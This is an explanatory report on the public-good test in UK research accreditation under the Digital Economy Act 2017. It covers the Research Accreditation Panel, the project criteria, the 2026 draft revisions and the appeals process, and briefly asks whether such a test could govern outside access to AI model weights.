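# The public-good test in UK research accreditation, and whether it could govern access to AI model weights

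## The law, the Panel and the data it opens to researchers

The public-good test is one of the conditions a research project must meet before researchers in the United Kingdom can work with certain unpublished government data. It is part of an accreditation system that Parliament created in Part 5, Chapter 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* (the Act). Public authorities gather records on people and firms in their ordinary work, such as what someone earned, which benefits they claimed or which school they attended. The Act lets the authorities share those records for research once the data has been "de-identified", or processed so that nobody is reasonably likely to work out whom a record describes. The UK Statistics Authority (the Authority), a statutory body, must also accredit the organisation that prepares the data, the researchers who use it and the research project.

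### What section 64 permits

Section 64 of the Act, fully in force since 1 May 2018, allows a public authority to disclose information to another person for research if it holds that information in connection with its functions. If the information is personal, six conditions apply. Personal information is any information that relates to a particular person, including a company. A record of someone's earnings remains personal after their name is removed, because it still relates to them, so the conditions continue to apply.

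First, the data must be de-identified. The record must not state the person's identity, and it must not be reasonably likely that anyone could deduce it from the record, alone or combined with other information. Everyone who prepares the data must take reasonable steps to minimise the risk of accidental leaks and to prevent deliberate ones. Only the public authority, or somebody involved in preparing the data, may hand it over. The Authority must have accredited the research and everyone who prepares, receives or uses the data. Finally, those who prepare or disclose the data must have regard to a code of practice, which the Authority writes and both Houses of Parliament had to approve.

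The public-good test comes from the duty to accredit the research. Section 71 requires the Authority to publish the conditions that research must meet, including that it is in the public interest. The Act does not define the public interest, so the Authority had to, after consulting the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator), the tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), a Cabinet Office minister and the devolved governments. The result is the second part of the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018), called the Criteria here. The Authority treats "public interest" as meaning "public good", a phrase from an earlier statistics statute. It keeps that reading in the draft text of its *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026).

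The big gap in section 64 is that it does not cover information an authority holds in connection with health services or adult social care. Researchers may still get such data by other legal routes, and the Authority will accredit a project that combines it with data shared under the Act, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*.

Where section 64 applies, a disclosure under it does not breach any duty of confidence or other restriction on disclosure, but everyone involved must still comply with data protection law. A person who receives personal information for research and unlawfully passes on details that identify someone can go to prison for up to two years if they know the disclosure is unlawful or are reckless about whether it is. The rule for HMRC's data is stricter because the prosecution need not show knowledge or recklessness.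 Instead, the accused has to prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public.

### Why accreditation does not guarantee access

Section 64 uses the word "may", and nothing in Chapter 5 obliges a data owner, the public authority that holds the data, to share it with anyone. The UK Statistics Authority's code describes the power as a "permissive gateway", meaning that it removes legal obstacles for an owner that wants to share but leaves the owner free to refuse. The Authority also tells applicants that research use is "always at the data owner's discretion". HMRC, which is one of those owners, takes the same view. Its guidance, *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, states that HMRC must still consider the cost of a disclosure, and check that it complies with data protection law, even when a legal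 gateway exists.

A researcher therefore needs approval from two bodies. The Authority checks the project against published Criteria. The owner decides whether to share its data, and Chapter 5 neither lists acceptable reasons for refusal nor lets the researcher appeal against one. An owner that agrees may charge for the work, though a public authority may not charge more than the work costs. An owner can also agree once for many projects, since the code allows an organisation that stores de-identified data to offer it to further accredited projects if the owner has consented to that reuse.

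The Research Accreditation Panel (the Panel), which oversees accreditation for the Authority, expects the owner's agreement before it considers a project and will accredit without it only in rare cases, according to its terms of reference in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026). A request that an owner turned down at the start may therefore never become an application, and outsiders won't find it in the list of accredited projects.

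### Who does what

Suppose an economist wants to know whether pupils from different kinds of school go on to earn different wages. An education department holds the school records and HMRC holds the earnings, so both are data owners and must agree. An accredited processor, meaning an organisation with the Authority's approval to handle such data, matches the two sets of records and removes the identities. That processor, or another one, then places the result in a secure environment, also called a trusted research environment, which is a controlled computer system where the economist can analyse the data under supervision. Staff check the results before release so that no published table identifies a person or a firm.

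The economist needs accreditation too, which requires evidence of research qualifications or experience and sometimes a course on the safe use of data. Accredited researchers may use data only for accredited projects on which they are named.

Processors can be accredited to prepare data, to give researchers access to it, or to do both. The register in the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* lists twelve processors with current accreditation and one, the Integrated Data Service, that has lost it. Of the twelve, five only prepare data, two only give access and five do both, so seven can give researchers access. In Scotland, the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre and National Records of Scotland prepare data, and the Electronic Data Research and Innovation Service provides access. To be accredited, a processor must show that it meets the controls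 in ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and receive a site visit. Accreditation normally lasts up to five years, with reviews during that time.

The Authority's position is a little awkward because it writes the Criteria and accredits projects against them, while its executive office, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), produces official statistics, holds data that researchers want and runs two of the twelve processors. The Authority created the Panel, which Chapter 5 does not mention, to provide independent oversight. The Panel decides on processors and on project applications that seem to need independent advice. Routine applications do not go to it.

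The Panel's terms of reference, revised in June 2026, require an independent chair appointed by the National Statistician. The Panel must also have at least six independent members, who should be senior researchers from different specialisms and sectors, such as universities, business and charities. At least three members represent data providers in the UK government and the devolved administrations, and one senior member represents the National Statistician. Members who joined or were serving in March 2026 began five-year terms then, except those who sit on the Panel because of the office they hold.

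The Panel's published list has seven independent members, including the chair, Paul Boyle, vice-chancellor of Swansea University. Their fields include geography, demography, social statistics and clinical analysis. Another eleven members represent government departments and devolved administrations, among them officials of HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions. Members must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, step aside from decisions that raise a conflict. Government representatives still outnumber independent members, so the Panel involves outside researchers in the Authority's decisions without giving them control.

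### The older route for approved researchers

Researchers could access some official data long before 2018. Section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for the Authority's members and staff to disclose personal information that the Authority holds. One exception allows disclosure to an "approved researcher", an individual the Authority has granted access for statistical research. Before granting access, the Authority must consider whether the individual is a fit and proper person and what they want the information for. The individual must also sign a declaration that they understand the confidentiality rules.

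The 2007 route, section 39, covers only information that the Authority itself holds, in practice unpublished ONS data, whereas section 64 covers information from across public authorities. But section 39 demands less of a project. It approves a person, taking purpose into account, and does not require the project to be accredited separately or expressly require the research to be in the public interest.

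The two routes now differ little in day-to-day practice. Since 9 September 2021 the Panel has overseen projects on both, and the Authority applies the same Criteria to both. So the public-good test also governs projects for which the 2007 statute does not spell it out. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list both kinds of project together, with each project's legal route, researchers, data, processing environment and accreditation date.

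### The Five Safes

People who work with confidential data in Britain usually explain these controls through the ONS's Five Safes framework. Safe data has had identities removed. Safe people have the training and accreditation to use it. Safe settings are the secure environments, and safe outputs are results that have passed inspection before release. Safe projects have an acceptable purpose, and the public-good test is part of this category. The Authority models access under the Act on the framework and treats project accreditation as the safe-projects step.

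Descriptions of that step vary in what they require the test to do. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, asks in *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* whether a use is appropriate, ethical and "clearly for the benefit of the public". In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava ask about both public benefit and excessive risk. The regulator's *the success and potential evolution of the 5 safes model* describes safe projects more briefly, as those that data owners approve for the public good. That description combines two decisions that the Act separates, since the owner controls the data and the Authority judges the public interest.

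Under the Act, the public-good test is only one of several controls on risk. The main risk with this data is that somebody will identify a person or a firm, and the other four safes address it directly: the processor removes identifying details, the researcher is trained, the environment restricts what anyone can do, and staff check the outputs. A project must also meet a separate ethics condition. The public-good test can be fairly generous as long as these other controls work.

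### The size of the system

When the UK Statistics Authority opened its consultation on revised Criteria on 31 July 2026, it gave its latest totals of more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 accredited processing environments and nearly 1,300 accredited projects since section 64 came into use. It was revising the Criteria because they were more than five years old and it wanted to be sure they still suited a changing research community, society and technology. It used a survey and focus groups from 2025 to help draft the revisions, and the consultation closed on 23 October.

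Those figures show that the system is well past the pilot stage and has a long record of decisions. But they include only successes, so they cannot show how hard the test is to pass.

### Model weights and the question for AI

Some research on artificial intelligence also depends on material that its holder may prefer not to release. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which play an important part in determining the model's output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them private, and somebody has to choose which outside projects may use them. The question is whether a test like the one in the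 Criteria could be used to choose well among safety, interpretability and evaluation projects. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after its release.

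## What counts as serving the public good

The Authority took the phrase "public good" from section 7 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, which gives the Authority the objective of promoting official statistics that "serve the public good". Under section 7, serving the public good "includes in particular" informing the public about social and economic matters and helping to develop and evaluate public policy. The words "includes in particular" mean that other things can count as well.

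Parliament wrote that definition for official statistics, such as the unemployment rate, and it fits other people's research only loosely. For instance, it does not settle whether checking somebody else's findings serves the public good. For research under the Act, the UK Statistics Authority added a more specific list of purposes. According to a footnote in its 2018 Criteria, the list reflects the one already used in the older scheme for approved researchers. The working definition of the public good therefore comes more from an administrative scheme than from either statute.

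### Six purposes and seven boxes

Under the Criteria, a project's primary purpose must be to serve the public interest in at least one of six ways. The application form has seven boxes for them because it splits one way into two, checking official statistics and checking other research, as the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Application Guidance* (2021) shows.

| Purpose in the Criteria | Version on the application form |
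|---|---|
| Evidence for public policy decisions | The same |
| Evidence for delivering public services | The same |
| Evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefit to the economy, society or people's quality of life | The same, but limited to the UK and people in it |
| Replicating, validating, challenging or reviewing research, including official statistics and proposed publications | Two boxes, one for official statistics and one for existing research |
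| Significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends or events | The same |
| Improving the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research, including official statistics | The same, but limited to existing statistical information |

Applicants must be able to fill in at least one box and should fill in every box that applies.

The first part of the 2018 document, the code of practice, introduces the six purposes with "for example", which leaves room for others. But the Authority accredits projects against the second part, the Criteria, which requires at least one of the six.

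Some worthwhile research is hard to fit into that list. The purpose of extending understanding covers only social or economic matters, so a project that mainly produces a new statistical technique does not clearly fit any of the purposes. Under the guidance, applicants should mention any contribution to research methods, but they would still have to argue that a better method improves existing statistics or helps with one of the other purposes.

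A replication study can pass the test even if it only confirms an earlier result. An earlier text of the UK Statistics Authority's code, from March 2018, gave the example of replication that leads to improvements in existing research. The final code dropped the reference to improvements, and the Criteria never had one.

### One purpose is enough, but it must be primary

The Criteria do not define "primary". On the word's ordinary meaning, a project may have several aims as long as serving the public interest is the main one, so a doctoral student can also want a degree and a consultant can also want a fee. But the Criteria give no method for deciding which aim is the main one.

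In practice the Authority has to rely largely on what applicants write. The form allows up to 500 words on the purpose of the research and 1,000 on the methods, plus a 100-word abstract for the public register. Anyone doing the research for an organisation other than their employer must also name that sponsor, which according to the guidance helps the Authority understand the project's risks and benefits. These details would expose a crude mismatch between the stated and real purposes, but they would be less useful against an applicant with a commercial aim who knew how to write a policy case.

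After accreditation, the Authority may suspend or withdraw a project that is no longer in the public interest. This power would matter most if the work differed from what the application described.

An applicant gains no formal advantage by listing more than one valid purpose. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Project Accreditation Example Application* (2021) advises applicants to complete only the statements that apply, and notes that a single type of impact can be enough. The Criteria contain no points system or minimum size of benefit. The closest they come to a threshold is the word "significantly", which they do not define and which applies to two of the purposes: benefiting the economy or people's lives, and extending understanding.

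This makes the purpose test fairly easy for social scientists to meet. A competent study of wages, schools or crime will usually provide evidence for some policy decision, and if it doesn't, it may still extend understanding of a social trend. A project is more likely to fail the test because it is badly explained than because of its field.

The guidance does require more than a good aim. Applicants must show that a full project "will deliver clear public benefit to the UK", which means predicting results. The example application calls for them to name specific policies or decisions the research could inform, and to say who would benefit, how large the benefit might be and what they will do to get the findings noticed. A researcher who sincerely intends to serve the public could still have trouble answering. In the UK Statistics Authority's experience, researchers often do, which is partly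 why it wrote the guide *Considering Public Good in Research and Statistics* (2021).

### Who has to benefit, and who may profit

Only one of the six purposes specifies whose good counts. It covers projects that provide evidence for decisions likely to significantly benefit people in the UK, UK nationals, or people born in the UK who now live abroad. Under this purpose, a Polish nurse in Leeds counts, as does someone born in Cardiff who has since become Australian. A French family in France doesn't, however much the research might help them.

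The other purposes have no such limit. Under the Criteria alone, research with British data could qualify by extending understanding of an economic trend that mattered mainly to other countries. The guidance requires every full project to benefit the UK, but the Panel may not be able to enforce this firmly. The UK Statistics Authority's terms of reference confine the Panel's decisions on projects to compliance with the published Criteria, and the guidance is a separate document. This may seldom matter, since research on British records will usually benefit the UK in some way.

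The benefit can also be limited to part of the population. The example application includes a question about whether the benefit would go to a particular group or the whole population, and either answer is acceptable. A study that helped only care leavers, or only people in one region, could pass.

The conditions for projects do not mention commercial gain. They do not exclude companies or limit what a researcher may earn, and the guidance expressly provides for consultants under contract. The Criteria do limit processors' fees, and a processor can lose accreditation for charging more than is ordinarily allowed for recovering costs. That rule protects researchers from high charges and does not restrict what they do with their findings.

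A company therefore faces two indirect limits. Profit cannot be the primary purpose of its project, and it must publish the results, so its competitors can read them. The duty to publish is probably the stronger limit because it is much easier to check whether a company has published its results than to establish the primary purpose of its project.

### The missing comparison with harm

An applicant meets the public-interest condition by showing that the project has a qualifying primary purpose. The condition does not require the Authority or anyone else to weigh the project's benefits against the harm it might do.

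The 2018 code does contain comparisons of this kind, but for other decisions. Public authorities and processors are supposed to publish information about the data they share, though the code lets them consider whether the risks of publishing would outweigh the potential public benefits. Its proportionality principle compares the burdens and costs of making data available with the anticipated benefits of the research. Those costs are for supplying the data, such as staff time, and do not include the damage that a published finding might cause.

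A project's potential harms are assessed mainly under the ethics condition. The Authority may ask for evidence that applicants have considered ethical issues and, where somebody has raised a concern, that they have a strategy for reducing its impact. This evidence can cover consent, the risks of new technologies, human oversight of the research and the views of the public. The application form has a separate question about any "adverse effects" the applicant has identified and what they will do about them.

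The Authority's ethics guide comes closest to a real weighing of a project's benefits against its risks. It encourages researchers to reflect on both, and the UK Statistics Authority's checklist in the guide includes how likely the benefits are as well as what they might be. But this is advice for applicants, and the Criteria do not require the people who decide to do the same.

These provisions all encourage an applicant to notice and reduce harm, but none sets a level of remaining harm at which the application should be refused. The Authority could presumably still refuse a dangerous project on ethical grounds, since it decides each case on the content and nature of the proposal. But it would have to rely on its own judgement, with little guidance from the text.

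There is a reasonable case for leaving the comparison out. Research on benefits or school funding often helps one side of a political argument and hurts the other. If the Authority had to count an unwelcome finding as a harm, a government department could object to research that showed its policy had failed. Under the Criteria, good evidence is valuable whichever side it supports, which avoids this problem. The case is much weaker for research whose findings or methods could be used to injure people, which is rarely a concern with statistics on wages or exam results.

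### The Panel's other four questions

Public benefit is the first of five questions on the Panel's published list. The Panel also asks whether a project has demonstrable analytical merit and is feasible, whether the researchers have dealt sufficiently with any privacy implications, and whether the project has completed a formal ethical review.

Analytical merit concerns whether the proposed method could answer the research question. Under the guidance, applicants should give enough detail for an experienced researcher to understand the planned model, how they will deal with bias and what size of effect they would consider important. A project may be infeasible because the data cover too few people, for example, or because the chosen secure environment lacks the necessary software.

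The Criteria's conditions for projects do not name analytical merit or feasibility. Both are still relevant to the public good because a study that cannot answer its question gives policymakers no evidence, and a badly designed one may give them false evidence. An applicant with an admirable purpose can therefore still face objections to the choice of comparison group.

The privacy question overlaps with the legal duty to protect personal information and with the controls in the secure environment. For "formal ethical review", applicants can use an existing ethics body, including one in their own organisation, such as a university committee, or complete the Authority's self-assessment form, which the Authority then considers. The Panel can refer difficult cases to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee.

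The Authority also changed the required ethical standard while writing the code. The March 2018 text required "the highest ethical standards" from everyone involved. The final version requires standards appropriate to the nature of the research, which is easier to apply to a low-risk project but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

Because the Panel asks the five questions separately, nothing on its list allows a large public benefit to make up for poor privacy protection. This partly compensates for the lack of any comparison between benefit and harm, since the Panel does not need to decide how much privacy a better jobs policy is worth if it can insist on adequate protection in every case. The approach works for harms that have their own question, and privacy is the only specific harm that does.

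### Open results and no more data than necessary

A project must also meet conditions on what happens to its results. Researchers must state in their application what they intend to do and what impact they expect. After the project, the 2018 Criteria require them to make all results openly available in a form that should last. They must acknowledge the public authority that supplied the data, so that others can verify the work, and commit to discussing useful findings with the people most concerned.

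Publication is closely tied to the purpose test. Under the guidance, the Authority is unlikely to find a public good in research whose findings stay private. A website, a press release or an announcement of a new policy decision can be enough, so researchers do not need to publish in an academic journal.

The guidance allows exemptions in exceptional circumstances, such as sensitive work on national defence policy. An exemption may be temporary, and government researchers can sometimes delay publication until ministers have announced a decision. The Criteria, however, require publication of all results and contain no exemption.

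Exploratory projects let researchers spend up to 12 months learning what a dataset can support before they propose a full study. Researchers may not publish the results or take them out of the secure environment, so these projects can serve the public good only through the later research they make possible.

The data must also suit the research, and applicants must request no more than the project requires. They have to explain why published or aggregate figures would not be enough, because the guidance permits access to unpublished data only for research that cannot be done without it. According to the example application, the years of data requested should also be proportionate to the question. Someone studying a policy change in 2016 would need a good reason to request records from the 1990s.

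This condition limits how much access a generous purpose test allows. Almost any labour economist can name a policy that their work might inform, but they can make a case only for the earnings records their question needs, not for every one the government holds.

### The draft that may replace the 2018 text

The Authority began reviewing the Criteria in 2025 and soon fell behind schedule. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) record a plan to publish any new version by spring 2026. Three months later, the Authority expected to start the statutory consultation that spring instead, but didn't open it until 31 July 2026.

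For projects, the draft in the *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation leaves the purpose test alone and changes the conditions around it.

| Condition | 2018 Criteria | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Primary purpose must fall under at least one of six headings | The same six headings |
| Results | All results open and lasting once the project is complete | Outcomes open and lasting within a reasonable time, with exceptional delays or omissions if the reason is public |
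| Ethics | Authority may ask for evidence, and for a strategy where somebody has raised concerns | Every proposal must address ethical issues and include a strategy for limiting expected adverse effects |
| Data | Suitable, and no more than the project requires | Suitable, necessary and proportionate |

In exceptional circumstances, the draft would also let the Authority allow researchers to publish results late or leave out details that would "jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest". This would give exemptions a proper basis in the Criteria, and the Authority would have to put its justification on a public register. The ground for omitting details is narrow. A company that merely wanted to keep a useful finding from its competitors would struggle to show that publishing it would harm the public interest.

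The draft ethics condition is stricter in one respect, because applicants would have to plan for adverse effects even if nobody had raised a concern. It is also shorter and drops the 2018 list of possible evidence, including the reference to the views of the public. It still has no rule for weighing any remaining harm against the expected benefit.

A new condition would also require processors to assess the ethical, social and public-interest implications of the datasets they accept, and to raise serious concerns with the data owner or the Authority. Processors could then catch problems that an applicant had missed or played down, though the duty concerns datasets more than the purpose of each project.

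The wording on data is probably less strict than it looks. The word "necessary" is new to this condition, but the guidance already requires applicants to show that published data would not be sufficient. The draft mostly moves existing practice into the formal rules.

In September 2025, members of the Research Accreditation Panel asked whether the revised Criteria belonged to the statutory code and had to go before Parliament (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025*, 2025). The minutes do not record an answer. The 2018 document describes only its first part as the code that the Act requires, which suggests that the Criteria could change separately. According to the Panel's December 2025 minutes, final approval rests with the Authority's Board.

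There is no sign that the Board has given that approval. At the start of December 2026, the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act* page and the Panel's page both still listed the July 2018 Criteria as the basis for accrediting projects. The Panel's next meeting was listed for 15 December. The 2018 text applies until the Authority adopts a new version.

### A worked example on minimum wages

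One accredited project, number 2020/015 on the public register, is titled "Minimum wages and technology adoption". The following explanation of how such a project could meet the test is based on that title, not on what its researchers wrote.

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a higher minimum wage leads firms to replace low-paid workers with machines or software. The clearest purpose is to provide evidence for public policy, and that would be enough by itself. The government sets the minimum wage and would want to know whether an increase was likely to speed up automation.

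The project could also extend understanding of an economic trend if the answer was new. It could count as replication if it tested a result from an earlier study. Applicants could also argue that it would support decisions that benefit people in the UK, but this would be harder because they would need to identify a decision and explain why the benefit was likely to be significant. For example, colleges might use the findings to plan courses for workers whose jobs were at risk.

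The case for the remaining purposes looks weak. A study of firms' investment isn't designed to improve a public service, though a jobcentre might find the results useful. It wouldn't improve official statistics either, unless the researchers also produced a better measure of the technology that firms use. A sensible applicant would explain the policy purpose in detail, perhaps add the one about economic trends, and leave the rest blank.

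Suppose a maker of self-service tills pays for the same study to find out which kinds of shop are likely to become customers. The data and calculations could be identical, but the primary purpose would be to sell tills, so the project should fail. The Authority would have to infer this purpose from the sponsor's name and the description of the research. If the company won approval by presenting the study as policy research, it would still have to publish the findings.

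The results might also hurt the people the minimum wage is meant to help. If the researchers found that raising it led to job losses, employers could use the study to argue against the next increase. This risk would not count against the project under the public-interest condition, because ministers need accurate evidence whether or not it supports a higher wage. The applicants might mention the risk on the form and explain how they would present the findings carefully.

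Analytical merit could be the hardest part. A national minimum wage applies to every employer, so the researchers have no group of unaffected firms for comparison. They could compare firms with many low-paid workers to firms with few. But a supermarket and a law firm may have been automating at different speeds anyway, and the researchers would need to explain in their application how they would separate that difference from the effect of the wage.

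The study would be feasible only if records measured spending on technology well enough and covered the same firms as the pay data. Privacy would matter for companies as well as workers, because readers might recognise a very large employer in a small industry from a table of results even without its name.

The researchers would also have to explain why they needed unpublished records. Published averages might show that pay and investment both rose in retail, but not whether the shops with the most low-paid staff were the ones buying the machines. To answer that, they would need data on individual firms for the years around each wage increase, and they would have to justify any request for earlier data.

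## How an application is decided

The economists studying minimum wages would start by choosing the secure environment where they wanted to work and contacting its support staff, rather than the Authority or the Panel. The support staff handle an application for most of the process.

### Preparing the application

The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* says researchers should ask the support staff about requirements and timelines, then send them the completed form. The staff can also discuss acquiring data that their catalogue lacks, and what it would cost. ONS also advises applicants to check that a dataset has the variables they need, and to list in their initial application any outside data they want to bring in. If the economists left out a survey of firms' software, adding it later could delay the project.

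ONS's *2022 SRS Year in Review* describes what happened next at the Secure Research Service (SRS), an ONS environment where researchers analyse data. Staff first looked for missing sections, overlong answers and problems with the research team. They sent the ethics form to the Centre for Applied Data Ethics, which the Authority had set up to advise researchers. They then considered whether the requested data could produce the promised public benefit, including whether the records could be linked. Here they paid particular attention to the public good, and could question applicants about it more than once before the application met the Act's requirements.

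Applicants and support staff therefore work through much of the public-good test before anyone makes a formal decision. If the economists wrote only that their study would "inform policy", the staff would probably ask which policy. An application with a weak explanation is more likely to be returned with questions than refused.

Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers use Scottish public data, explains in *About the Digital Economy Act* that the ethical review need not involve a research ethics committee because research on anonymised data involves no decisions or interventions about individuals. Many applicants were already using the UK Statistics Authority's self-assessment form in 2020. Panel members asked for guidance on how the form weighted answers, according to the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Monday 7 December 2020* (2020).

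### When the data owner must agree

The economists would also need approval from the departments that hold the pay and investment records, unless those departments had already agreed to let accredited projects use them.

The Panel used to require all data owner approvals before it decided on a project. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Thursday 22 October 2020* (2020) records the Panel's confirmation that it could decide on a project that had no sponsor yet, as long as "full and final data owner approvals" were in place. An earlier version of the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference*, with a membership list from August 2022, has the same rule, with no exceptions.

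In May 2025, the Panel considered a government project on business growth that needed HMRC data, but HMRC had not yet agreed. The Authority's head of legal and data services told the Panel that the Criteria did not require prior approval, and that its absence should not block an otherwise suitable project. As a compromise, the Panel accredited an exploratory project using only ONS data until HMRC agreed. Members also worried that applicants might use the Panel's decision to pressure data owners (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025*, 2025).

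The June 2026 terms are softer, since they let the Panel accredit a project in rare cases subject to the owner's later approval.

The order in which the owner and the Panel decide affects who has the stronger position, and the current rule mostly protects the owner. If the owner goes first, it can turn down a study before anyone independent has considered its value. If the Panel goes first, the owner can still legally refuse, but it would be refusing a project that the Panel has found to be in the public interest. Panel members saw this pressure on the owner as a risk, though a researcher who thought departments were too cautious might see it as an advantage.

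### The Project Accreditation Tool

Once the application is ready, the environment's staff check it against the Project Accreditation Tool, a checklist approved by the Panel. If the project complies, the Authority accredits it, and the Panel sees it only in the periodic reports it uses for oversight and audit. Staff refer other applications to the Panel where necessary.

One of the two reasons for a referral in the Panel's minutes is doubt about the research method. In March 2022 members agreed that the Authority's code did not require a review of methods before accreditation, and that it was not their place to identify researchers' biases (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Tuesday 8 March 2022*, 2022). But they did not want to ignore methods altogether, and in June they settled on asking whether a method is valid and can achieve the project's public good. If staff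 doubt that it can, the Authority should send the case to the Panel so that the researchers can also benefit from its advice (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Monday 27 June 2022*, 2022).

For the minimum-wage study, staff would therefore ask whether comparing firms that have many low-paid workers with firms that have few could produce an answer useful for policy, without having to decide whether this was the best possible design. The Panel's published questions still include analytical merit and feasibility, so members could examine the design more closely if the case reached them.

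The other reason is unusual breadth. A project may have many research questions, but the Panel decided in September 2024 not to accredit very broad or "mission-based" programmes because their public good would be harder to understand. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 September 2024* (2024), staff also had to refer any programme that explored the limits of accreditation. Members instead supported a quick way to add questions to an existing project. In May 2025, the Authority proposed a framework for programmes that would proceed by milestones, and the Panel asked it to add an approval process to go with them.

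It makes sense not to assess these programmes with a checklist, because staff can't judge whether a programme would inform a particular policy, as they could for a study of minimum wages, when its later questions haven't been written yet.

The tool puts support staff in an awkward position because they help applicants improve the form and then check whether it is good enough. They know the data well, which makes them useful judges of feasibility, but after weeks of helping with a project they may want it to succeed. The Authority's final decision and the Panel's audits are the main protections against this bias. In March 2022 the Authority also planned to check whether accredited projects were staying within their approved scope, choosing some at random and others by risk. The Panel welcomed the plan but warned that it would need a lot of staff time.

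### Cases that go to the Panel

The Panel considers referred applications by correspondence unless they need discussion at a meeting. Under the UK Statistics Authority's June 2026 terms, members receive applications that suit their expertise and do not conflict with their other interests. Each may receive up to four a month, and every member except the chair must take part. Members have five working days to send comments or a decision.

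At least four members must reply in writing, including at least one independent member, and all the members assigned to the case must explicitly approve the project. The Panel insisted on explicit approval when it moved to correspondence in 2020, asking for "positive rather than passive agreement". According to the Authority's web page for applicants, three members consider each application, but the Panel's own terms of reference require four.

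Approval by correspondence must be unanimous, so any assigned member can block it. The smallest valid group could consist of one academic and three government officials, though the terms require members to decide without personal or political influence.

A disputed application can go to a full meeting, which needs at least four members, including the chair or a delegate and an independent member. The terms do not set out how a meeting should resolve a disagreement. They require unanimity only for decisions by correspondence, so the chair might be able to accept a majority view at a meeting.

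### How the route changed

The Panel originally decided applications at meetings. In October 2020 it had thirteen new projects to consider and three that researchers had revised at its request. Its secretariat had already agreed that four others could go through by precedent, a shortcut for projects very similar to ones the Panel had accredited before. The December meeting had twenty-two new projects and another six precedent cases.

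That December the Panel moved its reviews to an online platform and cut its meetings to one a quarter. By the following March, the change had cut the average decision time from six weeks to eight working days, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Tuesday 9 March 2021* (2021). Members also had more time to read each application, since they no longer had to get through a large batch before a meeting.

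The Panel removed the precedent process from its terms in March 2021 because the new arrangements had replaced it. But the Authority expected newly available datasets to attract more applications, and members agreed to take on extra cases temporarily. The longer-term solution was the Project Accreditation Tool, which the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Tuesday 8 June 2021* (2021) describes as allowing processors and the Authority to accredit certain projects on the Panel's behalf. Members supported the tool but asked for regular checks that staff were following the agreed rules.

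A review after three months found that researchers were waiting less and that processors liked the tool. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 9 September 2021* (2021) show that the Panel agreed to remove two categories that repeated information from the ethical review. The Authority introduced another version of the tool in 2022, after it changed how it assessed methods.

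The precedent process and the tool both reduce the Panel's workload. Under the precedent process, a project could skip the Panel if it resembled an earlier one, which favoured familiar kinds of research and could have repeated an early mistake. The tool uses a checklist instead, so a new kind of study can take the quick route if it meets the conditions.

### A threshold without a ranking

When the Panel revised its terms in March 2021, it asked for one addition, a statement that it assesses each project's public good individually, "without comparisons with other ongoing research". The June 2026 terms do not include that wording, but they still confine the Panel to the published Criteria, which contain nothing about competition between projects.

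The public-good test is therefore a threshold. If two teams propose similar studies of minimum wages, both can pass even if one is stronger, so the Panel does not need to compare them. Research funders usually have to rank proposals because their money is limited, but the Panel has no fixed number of accreditations to give.

Assessing applications without ranking them suits data, because one team's analysis of earnings records does not stop another team from using them. The Panel also does not have to decide whether research on schools matters more than research on crime. Replication benefits in particular, because a ranking could make a second team with the same question look redundant, even though checking other people's research is an accepted purpose under the Criteria.

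The Panel still needs some idea of what people already know to decide whether a project would "significantly" extend understanding of an economic trend. The 2021 instruction rules out comparison with ongoing research, but not with finished work.

A threshold also can't determine which studies go first when staff time is short. Environments have limited capacity to prepare data and support researchers, and data owners have other work to do. In June 2022 the Panel acknowledged that departments need to prioritise their data sharing and to gain something from making data available. If a department can handle only one of two accredited studies this year, it will have to choose, and Chapter 5 of the Act gives it no criteria for doing so. The ranking that the Panel avoids may therefore still take place, with less public explanation.

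### Appeals

A refused applicant can appeal only about how the Panel reached its decision, not because they disagree with its judgement of the public good. They must provide enough evidence that the Panel did not follow its standard procedures, or that some other material irregularity affected the assessment.

| Stage | Rule in the June 2026 terms |
|---|---|
| Deadline for appealing | 28 working days from the initial decision |
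| Who hears the appeal | The Panel's chair, one of its independent members, and the chair of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee |
| Optional addition | An independent expert in the subject |
| Meeting | Within 15 working days of the deadline for appeals |
| Result | The applicant hears within 15 working days of the decision |
| Further appeal | None |

The hearing date depends on the deadline for appealing, so appealing early may not bring the hearing forward. Someone who appealed the day after a refusal could still wait until the 43rd working day for the hearing, more than eight weeks after the original decision.

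Two of the three regular members of the appeal panel come from the body whose conduct is in dispute. The independent member should, where possible, be someone who was not involved in the original judgement, and any member can send a delegate. The terms do not require the chair to step aside. This omission is less serious for cases decided by correspondence, because the chair is exempt from the rule that members must review applications. It is harder to defend when the chair led the meeting that made the decision.

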